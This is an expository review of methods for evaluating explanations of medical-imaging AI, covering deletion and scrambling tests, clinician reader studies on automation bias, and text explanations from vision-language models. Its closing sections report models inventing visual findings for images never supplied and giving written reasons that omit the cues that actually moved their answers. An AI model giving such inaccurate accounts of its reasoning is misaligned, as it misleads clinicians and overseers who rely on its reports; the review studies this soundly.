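The first two metrics measure how well the importance of the altered pixels correlates with the change in the output. Region Perturbation resembles a deletion test and averages the drop in the output as the regions ranked most important are removed. Infidelity is the squared error between the change the map predicts and the actual change.

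Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that these metrics are too unreliable for real use, especially in medicine. They also describe a problem with models that have a catch-all class, such as "no finding". When part of a healthy scan is covered, the model may still confidently classify it as healthy, so the curve stays flat whether the map is good or bad.

The team probably judged the metrics too harshly. The tree's path does identify the right pixels, but the team weighted each pixel by how well the tree's question about it had sorted the training images, whereas the metrics measure the pixel's effect on the output for one image. Region Perturbation scores also need not reach 1, since a prediction of 0.5 can fall by only 0.5.

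The drop between the two backgrounds is better evidence, because the explanations were generated in the same way for both. Three of the four metrics got much worse when black pixels stood out more. The paper describes all four as worse, but Region Perturbation barely changed. It is also unclear how far the results apply to ordinary heatmaps. *Meta-evaluating stability measures* (2024), which applies the same idea to consistency measures, notes that a tree's map consists of pixels scattered over the whole image instead of compact regions.

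### Benchmarks and metrics that avoid strange images

One way to avoid the out-of-distribution problem is to train the model on incomplete images. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) builds on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds assembled from parts such as beaks, wings and tails. The training images include birds with parts missing, so the network has already seen birds without wings. The true importance of the wings is then how much the output falls when they are removed.

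On black-and-white silhouettes of these birds, none of six explanation methods came close to the true importances, scoring between 0.29 and 0.38 on a similarity measure where 1 is perfect. LIME scored lowest on that measure but was best at separating important regions from unimportant ones, scoring 0.93 where chance is 0.5.

Even a benchmark like this depends on how it defines importance. If either the beak or the tail is enough to identify the bird, removing just one changes nothing, so both get an importance of zero. The paper also tested tables of numbers, where it defined a feature's importance as the change in output after lowering that feature by one hundredth of its range. That is almost the definition of a gradient, so plain gradients predictably scored 0.98.

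Other researchers have tried to repair the deletion test. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) multiplies the model's probability at each step by a score for how normal the altered image looks, then takes the area under the curve as usual. But a lower area still counts as better, so abnormal images can improve a map's score. An image with a probability of 0.8 and a normality of 0.1 adds as little to the area as one with a probability of 0.1 and a normality of 0.8. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024), which reports that deletion often ranks poor maps above better ones, replaces zeroed-out pixels with a perturbation meant to correct the distribution shift.

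Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) revisit retraining in *F-Fidelity*. In ROAR, the remove-and-retrain test, the shape of the removed area can reveal the label. If the maps for pneumonia always highlight the lower left lung, a new network can learn that missing pixels there mean pneumonia. F-Fidelity instead fine-tunes one copy of the model on images with pixels removed at random, so the missing pixels carry no information about the label. It then uses that same copy to test every explanation method.

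The test also never removes a larger share of an image than the maximum removed from the copy's training images. Suppose that limit is 10%, or 1,000 pixels of a 10,000-pixel image, and a heatmap highlights 4,000 pixels. Removing half of the highlighted pixels would exceed the limit by 1,000, so the test removes a random 1,000 of them instead.

To check their metric, Zheng and colleagues took a good explanation method and degraded it step by step with random changes, so they knew the correct ranking in advance. F-Fidelity recovered this ranking better than earlier metrics, one of which sometimes rated completely random maps above correct ones. This is good evidence that F-Fidelity detects added noise, but it is less clear whether it can rank two methods that fail in different ways, such as one that blurs and one that traces edges. The result also applies to the fine-tuned copy of the model,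 which may not rely on quite the same evidence as the original.

### Objections to the scrambling test

Scrambling the weights leaves the image intact but replaces the trained model with a mostly random network. Binder and colleagues argue that it is unclear what such a network has to do with any practical use of the trained one. They also show that noisy maps do well on the test, and prove that strong signals tend to survive scrambling. If one group of cells in a layer has activations at least ten times those of another group of the same size, and random weights replace the layer above, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more to a positive output. A correct map may therefore keep highlighting the same areas after scrambling.

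Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blame the choice of images. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so an untrained network's map may well highlight it, as a correct map for the trained network would. The two maps then look alike even if the explanation method works perfectly.

They therefore designed tasks in which trained and untrained networks should rely on different parts of the image. In one, each image showed a digit and sometimes an added shape, and they trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. In another, they joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backprop, which had failed the original test by Adebayo and colleagues, now did as well as plain gradients. Both highlighted the correct object, and their maps differed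 clearly from those of an untrained network.

This evidence consists mostly of example maps, but it matters for medical images, many of which are also centred on one object. A map from an untrained network might well highlight the cell in a tightly cropped blood cell photograph. Yona and Greenfeld still think a map should depend on the model, but they worry that almost every method can meet this requirement on a suitable task, which makes the test too weak to choose between methods.

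*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) offers two revised versions of the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). One of them, Smooth MPRT, averages each method's maps over about 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing them, so that noise is no longer mistaken for sensitivity to the model. It also randomises the network's parameters from the bottom layer up. Gradient methods' scores fell the most with this change.

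Efficient MPRT doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It scrambles the whole network and measures how much more complex the map becomes:

$$\frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $e$ is the original map, $\hat{e}$ is the map from the scrambled network, and $\xi$ is the entropy of the map's scores, which is high when the scores are spread evenly over many values. If the entropy rises from 2.0 to 2.5, the result is 0.25. A method that draws fresh noise each time gets about 0, because its maps are equally complex before and after scrambling. Entropy ignores position, so the result would also be 0 if the map's high scores moved from the left lung to the right but the set of scores stayed the same.

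The revised tests changed the rankings considerably. Under Efficient MPRT, Guided Backprop ranked above the plain gradient methods, the reverse of the 2018 result. Random maps usually ranked low, but in some settings Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad ranked below them by small margins. Hedström and colleagues also rated the tests' reliability by checking whether the results held steady under small changes and responded to disruptive ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69, and the revised versions between 0.53 and 0.74.

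Scrambling the network changed the maps from every explanation method tested, at least somewhat, so every method passed when the test was treated as a yes-or-no check.

### Claims that name their test

None of these tests can support the claim that Grad-CAM has high fidelity. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a finding by Tomsett and co-workers that the method ranked highest by one fidelity metric is often ranked lowest by another. It recommends using several metrics and reporting where they disagree.

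To be usable, a result must therefore be reported with what replaced the removed patches, how large the patches were, how much of the image was removed, and whether the test tracked the predicted class or the true one. It also needs a comparison with random removal under the same protocol. Random removal is an imperfect control because it scatters holes over the image, while following a heatmap usually removes neighbouring patches together. Removing patches in the order given by another patient's heatmap would produce holes of a more similar shape.

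On 116 test scans, removing patches in Grad-CAM's order lowered the breast MRI network's confidence faster than removing them at random. This held with attention masking, white masking and minimum-intensity replacement, but black masking showed no clear difference. A developer who reported only the attention-masking result would be using the best available protocol, but readers would not learn about the black-masking result.

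## Usefulness as the effect on clinicians' work

Usefulness is how much an explanation helps clinicians diagnose patients. *Evaluating Explainability* divides it into relevance to the clinical task and the clinician's ability to understand the explanation. Deletion tests and tests that scramble a model's weights involve no clinician, so a heatmap can do well on both without being useful.

An explanation's relevance depends on what the clinician still needs to know. A radiologist searching a chest CT for small nodules may benefit from a heatmap that points to one. A neurosurgeon grading a brain tumour has already found it, so a heatmap that marks the same tumour adds little.

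Understandability means that the clinician takes the right information from the explanation. A clinician might take the brightest patch on a Grad-CAM map for the most diseased part of the lung, which it need not be, and still find the map perfectly clear. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describe a study of 27 ophthalmologists who often thought they understood AI output better than they did. Evaluators therefore need questions with known answers, such as whether a dark area on the map must be free of disease. (It needn't be.)

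### Trust and preference are separate outcomes

Clinicians can like an explanation, or prefer it to others, without making better diagnoses. Trust is an especially poor measure of usefulness. A clinician who trusts an AI more will probably accept more of its wrong answers as well as more of its right ones. Trust helps only if it rises when the AI is right and falls when it is wrong, and a single questionnaire at the end of a session can't show that.

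Trust can also stay the same while performance gets worse. Ud Din and colleagues describe an experiment in which 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer with increasingly detailed AI support, from a confidence score up to maps of the tumour's location. The extra detail had no significant effect on trust, but the clinicians found the output harder to understand and their diagnoses became less accurate.

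Reading time is ambiguous too. A radiologist who finishes sooner may have grasped the case faster or may have checked less.

### What a reader study has to compare

Researchers can measure usefulness directly with a reader study, in which clinicians interpret similar cases under different conditions. Isolating the effect of an explanation requires three conditions: no AI assistance, the AI's output alone, and the output with the explanation. The change from the first condition to the second is the effect of the AI's output, and any change from the second to the third is the effect of the explanation.

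The order of the conditions matters because readers improve with practice, get tired, and remember cases. If a study has 120 cases and three conditions, the researchers can split the cases into three sets of 40 and give each reader a different set in each condition, so that nobody sees a case twice. They rotate the sets among the readers, so that every case appears in every condition, and randomise which condition each reader starts with. If every reader has to see every case three times, a gap of several weeks between sessions reduces the effect of memory, but the order of the conditions still needs to vary between readers.

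The researchers also need to score the cases where the AI was right separately from those where it was wrong. The main reason is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when it is wrong. Human-factors researchers first described it in aviation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, says the clearest estimate of its size comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast finding is, after seeing a suggestion for each one that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, so that the radiologists would trust the product, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

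The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestions were correct and 19.8% when they were wrong. Very experienced radiologists also did worse with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

Radiologists would have given some of those wrong ratings without AI, especially on the hardest cases. The unaided condition also helps estimate how many. If readers choose a particular wrong answer in 10% of unaided readings and in 40% after the AI has suggested it, the suggestion accounts for about 30 of those 40 percentage points.

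A model that is right 95% of the time makes only about ten errors in 200 cases, which is too few to compare explanations reliably, so researchers add errors or invent the AI's advice altogether. Readers who see wrong advice in almost a third of cases, as in the later part of Dratsch's experiment, may become more suspicious than they would be at work. The error rate in such a study can't be used to estimate how often automation bias will occur in a hospital, but the comparison between conditions can still be informative.

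### A lung CT study without an AI-only reading

*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (Nady, Salem and colleagues, 2026) reports a large gain from heatmaps. Three radiologists assessed 912 CT images, first without Grad-CAM heatmaps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% (from about 30 errors to one), and their reading time fell by about a quarter.

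The paper attributes the improvement to Grad-CAM. But a heatmap can also reveal the model's answer, because a bright spot over a nodule suggests that the model found cancer. One version of the model made only seven errors on 912 test images. A radiologist who simply copied its answers would have reduced their errors from about 30 to seven.

The published figures don't show how much the heatmaps improved the radiologists' accuracy, because the radiologists did not also read the images with the AI's answer alone. The heatmaps could account for 0.4 percentage points if accuracy with the answer alone would have been 99.5%, or 2.9 points if it would have been 97%. The radiologists were also looking at each image for the second time, so they could have caught some errors without the AI's help.

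The result is less secure than the number of images makes it look. The model's 912 test images came from only 24 patients, about 38 images each. If the radiologists read those same images, as the matching number suggests, they were repeatedly judging the lungs of the same 24 people.

### Biased models and heatmaps that revealed the bias

Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, included the comparison that the lung study lacks. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants reviewed descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

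Each clinician assessed two cases without AI, which gave a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. They then saw six cases with a model's predictions. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone. In three of the six cases the predictions came from a reasonably accurate standard model, and in the other three from a model that the team had deliberately biased. The changes from baseline, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals, were:

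| Model | Predictions alone | Predictions with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The harm from the biased models was much larger than the benefit from the standard model. Biased predictions caused a loss of 11.3 points, of which heatmaps recovered an estimated 2.3 (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). This result is compatible with a modest benefit from heatmaps or a small additional harm, but even the top of the interval is well below the full loss.

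The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that rated pneumonia as very likely in patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, rather than the lungs. This was a favourable test for heatmaps, because they showed what was wrong with the model. In one example, the patient didn't have pneumonia and the heatmap clearly marked irrelevant areas, yet some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia anyway.

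Such a map would help a developer looking for shortcuts, as would a heatmap that highlights a text marker. But the clinicians were trying to diagnose a patient, and some did not treat the strange highlights as a reason to reject the prediction. According to the University of Michigan, Jabbour accounts for this by saying that clinicians have to understand both an explanation and what it communicates. Someone can see that the spine is yellow without realising that the model is estimating the patient's age.

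The result matters for regulation because the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make their models' logic transparent so that clinicians can review it. A heatmap may formally satisfy that request, but in this experiment it did little to protect against a biased model.

### Boxes and example images for chest X-rays

Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) compared two kinds of explanation in a study of 220 US physicians, of whom 132 were radiologists and 88 worked in internal or emergency medicine. Most participants were still in training, and the median participant had been in practice for three years.

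Each physician opened eight chest X-rays in an online viewer and then saw advice on each from "ChestAId", which was presented as an AI tool that performed as well as experts. The advice was right in six cases and wrong in two, chosen at random, and came with a confidence figure between 65% and 94%. The physician could accept, edit or reject it. Each physician saw only one type of explanation, either local explanations, which drew boxes around the important regions of the X-ray, or global explanations, which compared the X-ray with a typical example of the suggested diagnosis.

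The share of correct diagnoses was:

| Advice | Local explanation | Global explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% (541 of 583) | 85.3% (617 of 723) |
| Wrong | 23.6% (45 of 191) | 26.1% (62 of 238) |

Physicians did clearly better with local explanations than with global ones when the advice was right. They did slightly worse with local explanations when it was wrong, but this difference could easily be chance, and the study had few such cases. The individual X-rays don't show a consistent pattern either. Wrong advice hurt accuracy more with local explanations on four of the eight X-rays and more with global explanations on the other four. When the tool reported pneumonia on a normal X-ray, 21% of physicians with local explanations and 39% with global ones still gave the right answer. When it misidentified a rib fracture as a lung nodule, 22% with local explanations and 6.5% with global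 ones did.

Taking the averages at face value, which kind of explanation is better overall depends on how often the AI is right. If $p$ is the share of cases with right advice, the advantage of local explanations in percentage points is:

$$(92.8 - 85.3)\,p + (23.6 - 26.1)(1 - p) = 7.5p - 2.5(1 - p) = 10p - 2.5$$

This is positive whenever $p$ is above 0.25. If the AI were right in 95% of cases, local explanations would have an average advantage of 7 points. Over 1,000 patients, clinicians using them would make about 71 more correct diagnoses among the 950 with right advice and about one fewer among the 50 with wrong advice.

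However, average accuracy is a poor measure of safety. Suppose local explanations had led physicians to follow every wrong suggestion, so that their accuracy when the AI was wrong fell from 23.6% to 0%. Local explanations would still give the higher average accuracy whenever the AI was right in more than about 78% of cases. An evaluator who reported only overall accuracy would then recommend them, even though physicians would no longer catch any of the AI's mistakes. Those mistakes may fall mainly on one group, such as the patients over 80 in Jabbour's example.

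Prinster and colleagues also measured simple trust, meaning how quickly a physician's diagnosis moves towards or away from the AI's advice. Physicians aligned with the advice faster with local explanations than with global ones. They took about 19 seconds rather than 23 when the advice was right, and the time saved was almost the same when it was wrong. Local explanations seem to have encouraged physicians to accept the advice with less checking, which helps when the advice is right.

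The physicians rated the advice as about equally useful with either kind of explanation, so a satisfaction survey would not have shown the difference in accuracy.

Two features of the study's design limit what it shows about real heatmaps. First, every participant saw an explanation, and none recorded a diagnosis before seeing the advice. The study can therefore be used to compare local with global explanations, but not to test whether either is better than the AI's answer alone. Second, three radiologists made the explanations by hand to imitate a good system. Because there was no model, the boxes couldn't have high or low fidelity, but they still affected diagnoses. This is one reason why a gain in usefulness can't replace a fidelity test.

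### A fall in automation bias among breast radiologists

*Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation* (Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging result for heatmaps. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists at one centre each read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart: first unaided, then with AI recommendations, then with recommendations and Grad-CAM heatmaps.

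The researchers secretly changed 30% of the recommendations by one category on a scale like BI-RADS, for example from "probably benign" to "suspicious". This gave 60 altered mammograms per reader, or 360 readings in each AI phase. In half of these the recommendation appeared before the radiologist had decided, which tests automation bias. In the other half it appeared afterwards, which tests whether radiologists abandon a correct first impression to match a wrong recommendation. AuntMinnieEurope gives these rates of biased decisions:

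| When the wrong recommendation appeared | AI output alone | AI output with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Before the radiologist's decision | 36.1% (65 of 180) | 17.8% (32 of 180) |
| After the radiologist's first reading | 33.9% (61 of 180) | 17.2% (31 of 180) |

Both rates fell by about half. The two least experienced radiologists had the largest drop in automation bias, from 41.7% to 20.0%. The two most experienced started at 30.0% and, with heatmaps, still made a biased decision in about one in six altered cases.

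The study's statistical model suggests a smaller effect than the raw counts do. The odds of automation bias were 65 to 115 with the AI output alone and 32 to 148 with heatmaps, so the raw odds ratio is about 0.38. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.56, with a confidence interval from 0.44 to 0.71. That is still a substantial reduction, but the 180 readings in each condition came from only six people, so they contain much less information than if each had come from a different person.

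The fixed order of the phases is a more serious weakness. Every radiologist saw the heatmaps last, after reading the same mammograms twice. By then they had worked through a phase in which almost a third of the recommendations were off by one category, and they may have become warier of the AI. A month's gap makes them less likely to remember individual images, but it does not address a general loss of trust. If half of the radiologists had seen the heatmaps in the second phase, the study could have separated the effect of the heatmaps from the effect of this growing wariness.

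The heatmaps may also have explained the model's original output rather than the recommendation radiologists saw, because Grad-CAM works from the model and the researchers changed the recommendation after the model had produced it. A radiologist might then have seen "suspicious" beside a map with no convincing hot spot. That mismatch would be a helpful warning, but a real system would not provide it, because its wrong recommendation and its heatmap would come from the same model.

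On the mammograms with unaltered recommendations, accuracy was 86.2% unaided and 90.1% with AI and heatmaps. As in the lung CT study, that comparison combines the benefits of the AI and the heatmap.

In a later commentary, *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane warns that heatmaps can make a wrong assessment feel more convincing. He advises forming a reading before opening the AI's output, and treating a heatmap as a prompt to look again.

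### Why the results differ

In Pesapane's study, radiologists' automation bias was 18 percentage points lower with heatmaps, while clinicians in Jabbour's study recovered only about two points of accuracy. The studies used different measures, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to need an explanation.

The size of the AI's error may be one reason the results differ. Pesapane's team shifted recommendations by a single category, so a radiologist who doubted the advice only had to move one category back. In Jabbour's study, a biased model could point to the wrong disease. A small error is harder to notice but easier to resist once a heatmap has made the radiologist look again. A single experiment with errors of one, two and three categories could test this explanation.

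The kind of error probably matters more. If the AI raises a false alarm, an expert can inspect the area the heatmap highlights and find it normal, but if the AI misses a cancer, the heatmap may highlight nothing to inspect. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that false-negative suggestions cut radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, from 71% to 39%. The radiologists also looked at those mammograms less often and for less time. A blank heatmap could easily reinforce that habit. None of the results above isolates the effect of heatmaps when the AI misses a cancer.

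Expertise does not clearly explain why the results of Pesapane, who tested breast specialists, differ from those of Jabbour, who tested general hospital clinicians. A specialist may see at once that a highlighted patch is ordinary tissue, but the least experienced readers in Pesapane's study gained the most. In Prinster's study, when the AI's advice was right, radiologists benefited more from local than from global explanations only if the AI reported low confidence, and the other physicians only if it reported high confidence. In an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*, annotated advice on chest X-rays significantly helped non-radiologists but helped radiologists only slightly. Experts have less to gain from good advice but are better able to reject bad advice, so which group benefits more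 in a study can depend on how often its AI is wrong.

Study design also explains some of the disagreement. Jabbour randomised hundreds of clinicians to see heatmaps or not, whereas Pesapane's six radiologists all saw them last. Where the two conflict, Jabbour's result deserves more weight as evidence about heatmaps in general. A study of 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, cited by Ud Din and colleagues, supports it. In that study, neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numerical details reduced reliance on wrong AI suggestions. The researchers designed the explanations by hand, so the study tested the format and not any particular explanation method.

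Pesapane's finding could still be right for breast specialists facing small errors. A study would need more readers, a randomised order, and heatmaps from the model that made the wrong recommendation to confirm it.

### What 51 studies measured

The broadest view comes from the review by Ud Din and colleagues, who searched five databases up to November 2025 and found 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations of medical images. They counted how many studies reported a positive effect on each outcome, using only those that had measured it explicitly:

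| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understandability | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Perceived clinical utility | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety when the AI is wrong | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Clinicians nearly always judged explanations useful, but only two of the six studies that tested safety found a benefit. In one of the two negative studies, clinicians went along with the AI 86% of the time, even on cases the researchers had chosen because the AI was wrong. The argument for explanations as a safeguard depends on whether they improve safety, and six studies is very few to settle that.

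The 23 positive results out of 34 for decisions include studies that compared AI plus explanation with AI alone and studies that compared it with no AI at all. One of the results that the review lists as positive comes from 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain MRIs. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a SmoothGrad heatmap. The heatmap added 0.8 of the 6 points gained, which was not statistically significant and amounts to one more correct scan for every five surgeons. Of the decisions that surgeons changed after seeing the heatmap, 31% changed for the worse.

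This study would have looked like good evidence for heatmaps if it had not included an AI-only condition. The number of positive results is therefore an upper limit on how many studies showed that the explanation itself helped.

Small samples are another reason for caution. The median study had ten clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias. Their rating treats any study with fewer than ten clinicians as high-risk, which would include Pesapane's study with its six readers, though they admit that the threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Still, the better studies of heatmaps tend to report less favourable results.

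Only four of these studies took place during real clinical work. In one, 45 emergency physicians received AI predictions with Grad-CAM maps while reading chest X-rays for COVID-19. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. Another reported significantly better diagnoses across three centres. None of the 51 studies followed clinicians for long enough to see whether they learn when to distrust an explanation or gradually stop looking at it. The review also found no measurements of patient outcomes.

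## Explanations in text, examples and altered images

Overlap scores and deletion curves need a number for every region of the image. A similar past case, an edited X-ray or a written paragraph has no such numbers, so most of the heatmap measures don't apply. The criteria do carry over, but an evaluator has to measure something different for each format:

| Criterion | Similar cases | Altered images | Written reasons |
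|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Near-identical images bring up the same cases | Near-identical images get the same edit | Near-identical images and reworded questions get reasons with the same content |
| Plausibility | An expert agrees that the cases share the relevant sign | The edited image looks real and the edit matches a known sign | A radiologist finds the statements true of the image |
| Fidelity | The shared sign is what made the cases similar to the model | The visible edit is what changed the output | The reasons change when someone alters the evidence that moved the answer |

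Usefulness keeps its definition and still requires a reader study.

### Similar cases

A prototype is a stored example, often a patch of a training image, that represents a typical sign of a disease. Hou and colleagues count prototypes among the methods that build the explanation into the model. The network scores how closely the new image resembles each prototype, multiplies each score by a weight, and adds the results. If an X-ray scores 0.9 for resemblance to a pneumonia prototype (weight 2) and 0.3 for resemblance to a healthy-lung prototype (weight −1), its pneumonia score is 1.8 − 0.3 = 1.5. Other systems look up similar cases only after the model has answered, so those cases may have played no part in the output.

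Consistency is easy to measure for explanations by example. If a system shows five stored cases, and four of them reappear after someone adds faint noise to the image, the agreement is 80%. For plausibility, a radiologist can rate whether the new image and each stored one share a sign.

Fidelity is harder to evaluate, even when the prototypes are part of the model. An evaluator can inspect the arithmetic, but the similarity scores come from a neural network. Two patches might score 0.9 because they came from the same scanner, while the doctor sees two similar opacities. The evaluator could edit the opacity out of the new image and check whether the similarity score falls, but there is no agreed test of this kind comparable to the deletion curve.

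On usefulness, Prinster's physicians did worse with comparison images than with boxes when the AI's advice was right.

### Altered images

A counterfactual explanation uses an altered copy of the image that gets a different output from the model, such as an X-ray edited just enough to change the output from "pneumonia" to "normal". The difference between the two images is the explanation. DeGrave's team used such images to investigate the COVID-19 models.

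Subtracting the original image from the edited copy gives a map of the changes, and evaluators can compare two such maps by SSIM or MSE, as they do with heatmaps. Many image generators start from random noise, so a tester should first run the same image twice to see how much the edit varies between runs.

A plausible edit must both look real and make medical sense. A copy of an X-ray that differs only in its text marker may look real, but no radiologist would accept the marker as a sign of pneumonia.

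The basic fidelity test is to run the model on the edited copy and see whether the output changes. However, the output may change because of something nobody can see, since tiny patterns of noise can also flip it. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* controls for this in its benchmark. The image editor removes the finding from the experts' box and, in a separate edit, alters the area outside it. A case is kept only if the first edit flips the model's answer and the second doesn't. This excludes cases where the model reacts to any edit, though it could still be reacting to some trace that the editor left inside the box.

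The largest gap in the evidence is on usefulness. The reader studies by Jabbour, Prinster and Pesapane tested heatmaps, boxes or comparison images, and none tested altered images.

### Agreement between written reasons

Vision-language models can write out reasons for their answers, and clinicians increasingly see these instead of heatmaps. To measure the consistency of two text explanations, it is better to extract the findings from each and compare the lists than to compare the wording. "There is a small effusion on the left" and "There is a small effusion on the right" differ by only one word but place the effusion on opposite sides. If one text lists an opacity, an air bronchogram and no effusion, and the other lists the opacity, no effusion and an enlarged heart, they share two of four distinct findings, an agreement of 0.5.

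Existing tests mostly check whether a model's answer is stable, without checking its reasons. For example, in *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) shuffled the answer options on 175 medical questions that required an image. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 66.3% to 70.9%, but accuracy doesn't measure whether the model gave the same reasons both times.

Banerjee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Trick-or-Treat*, came closer by comparing what models wrote about the same photograph in two settings. They took 40 real chest X-rays and generated two clinical photographs to go with each. One showed a sign of the same disease as the X-ray, such as chickenpox blisters beside a lung infection that chickenpox can cause. The other showed something unrelated, such as ordinary acne. Three models described each photograph alone and then together with the X-ray. These are the shares of the unrelated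 photographs in which the models reported a significant abnormality that wasn't there:

| Model | Photograph alone | Photograph with X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 25.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 37.5% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 35.0% | 45.0% |

Gemini's increase could be due to chance, since each figure is based on 40 photographs, but the other two increases are statistically significant. In one case, GPT-6 Astra correctly reported pale yellow nail polish when given only the photograph. When given the same photograph with an X-ray showing fluid around both lungs, it reported discoloured, thickened nails, which would fit a rare syndrome that causes both signs. A doctor reading that text would think two separate findings supported the diagnosis, although the model had reported the nail changes because of the fluid on the X-ray.

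A change in the description can be an improvement. When the photograph did match the X-ray, adding the X-ray made all three models more accurate, much as a doctor may look at a patient's nails more carefully after seeing the X-ray. A score based only on agreement would penalise that improvement, so it helps that Banerjee and colleagues knew what each photograph contained.

### Factually correct text

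A radiologist rates the plausibility of a text explanation by judging whether its statements are correct. This requires two ratings, one for the description of the image and one for the conclusion that usually follows, because either can be wrong.

Correct answers often come with poor reasons. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of GPT-4V, an early vision-language model, in which more than a third of the correct answers had a flawed rationale. Gu and colleagues read models' explanations by hand and also found correct answers with invented visual findings, though they don't report how often this happened.

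Models can write convincing explanations without seeing an image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro about images they had never supplied. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. The team also trained a small text-only model on questions and answers about chest X-rays. This model beat the radiologists' average score by more than 10% on held-out questions, and some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the reference ones.

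Some of the statements in such a text will be true by chance, because a model can guess common findings without using the image. To estimate how many, evaluators could have the model write the text without the image and ask a radiologist to check it against the image. The share of correct statements would serve as a chance level, as the lesion's share of the image area does for heatmaps. If 50% of the statements are correct without the image and 60% with it, the image improves the result by only 10 percentage points.

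### Whether the answer depends on the image

Fidelity is the hardest criterion to test for text because it requires checking both that the reasons reflect what the model used in the image and that the answer follows from those reasons.

If an answer doesn't depend on the image, no visual reason for it can be right. Lotfinia and colleagues tested whether answers depend on the image by asking 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, then repeating each question with another patient's X-ray. LLaVA-Med, a medical model, said "yes" every time it answered, whatever the image. Three other vision-language models changed 48% to 54% of their correct answers when the new X-ray had the opposite label, although all of those answers should have changed. They also changed 22% to 26% when the label was the same, although none should have changed. The study didn't examine written reasons, but it shows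 which models' visual reasons are suspect.

### Whether the reasons name what moved the answer

Evaluators can also add or remove a cue and check whether the text mentions it. Suppose 100 X-rays have a text marker, and removing it changes the model's answer on 30 of them. If the explanations for the original images mentioned the marker in 6 of those 30 cases, the model disclosed its reliance on the marker 20% of the time. But if the explanations also mentioned it in 14 of the other 70 cases, the rate is the same, so readers can't tell from a mention whether the marker affected the answer.

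Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, ran a similar experiment on 200 medical questions whose images had arrows, circles or other added marks pointing to the finding. They edited the marks out and ran each model ten times on both versions. Another AI model judged whether the reasons for the original image had used the mark. These are the averages for four families of models:

| Models | Reasons that used the mark | Of these, right answers that became wrong without it | Change in accuracy (points) |
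|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 41.4% | 4.9% | +0.23 |
| Qwen3.5 | 40.7% | 13.8% | −1.82 |
| Qwen3-VL | 36.6% | 4.6% | −0.83 |
| GPT | 19.0% | 8.1% | −1.18 |

The MedGemma and Qwen3.5 models cited the marks about equally often, but removing the marks turned a right answer wrong almost three times as often for Qwen3.5. Whether a model mentions a cue is therefore a poor guide to whether it depends on that cue. The third column may include some answers that would have changed between two runs on the same image, and it leaves out cases where the mark had led the model to a wrong answer.

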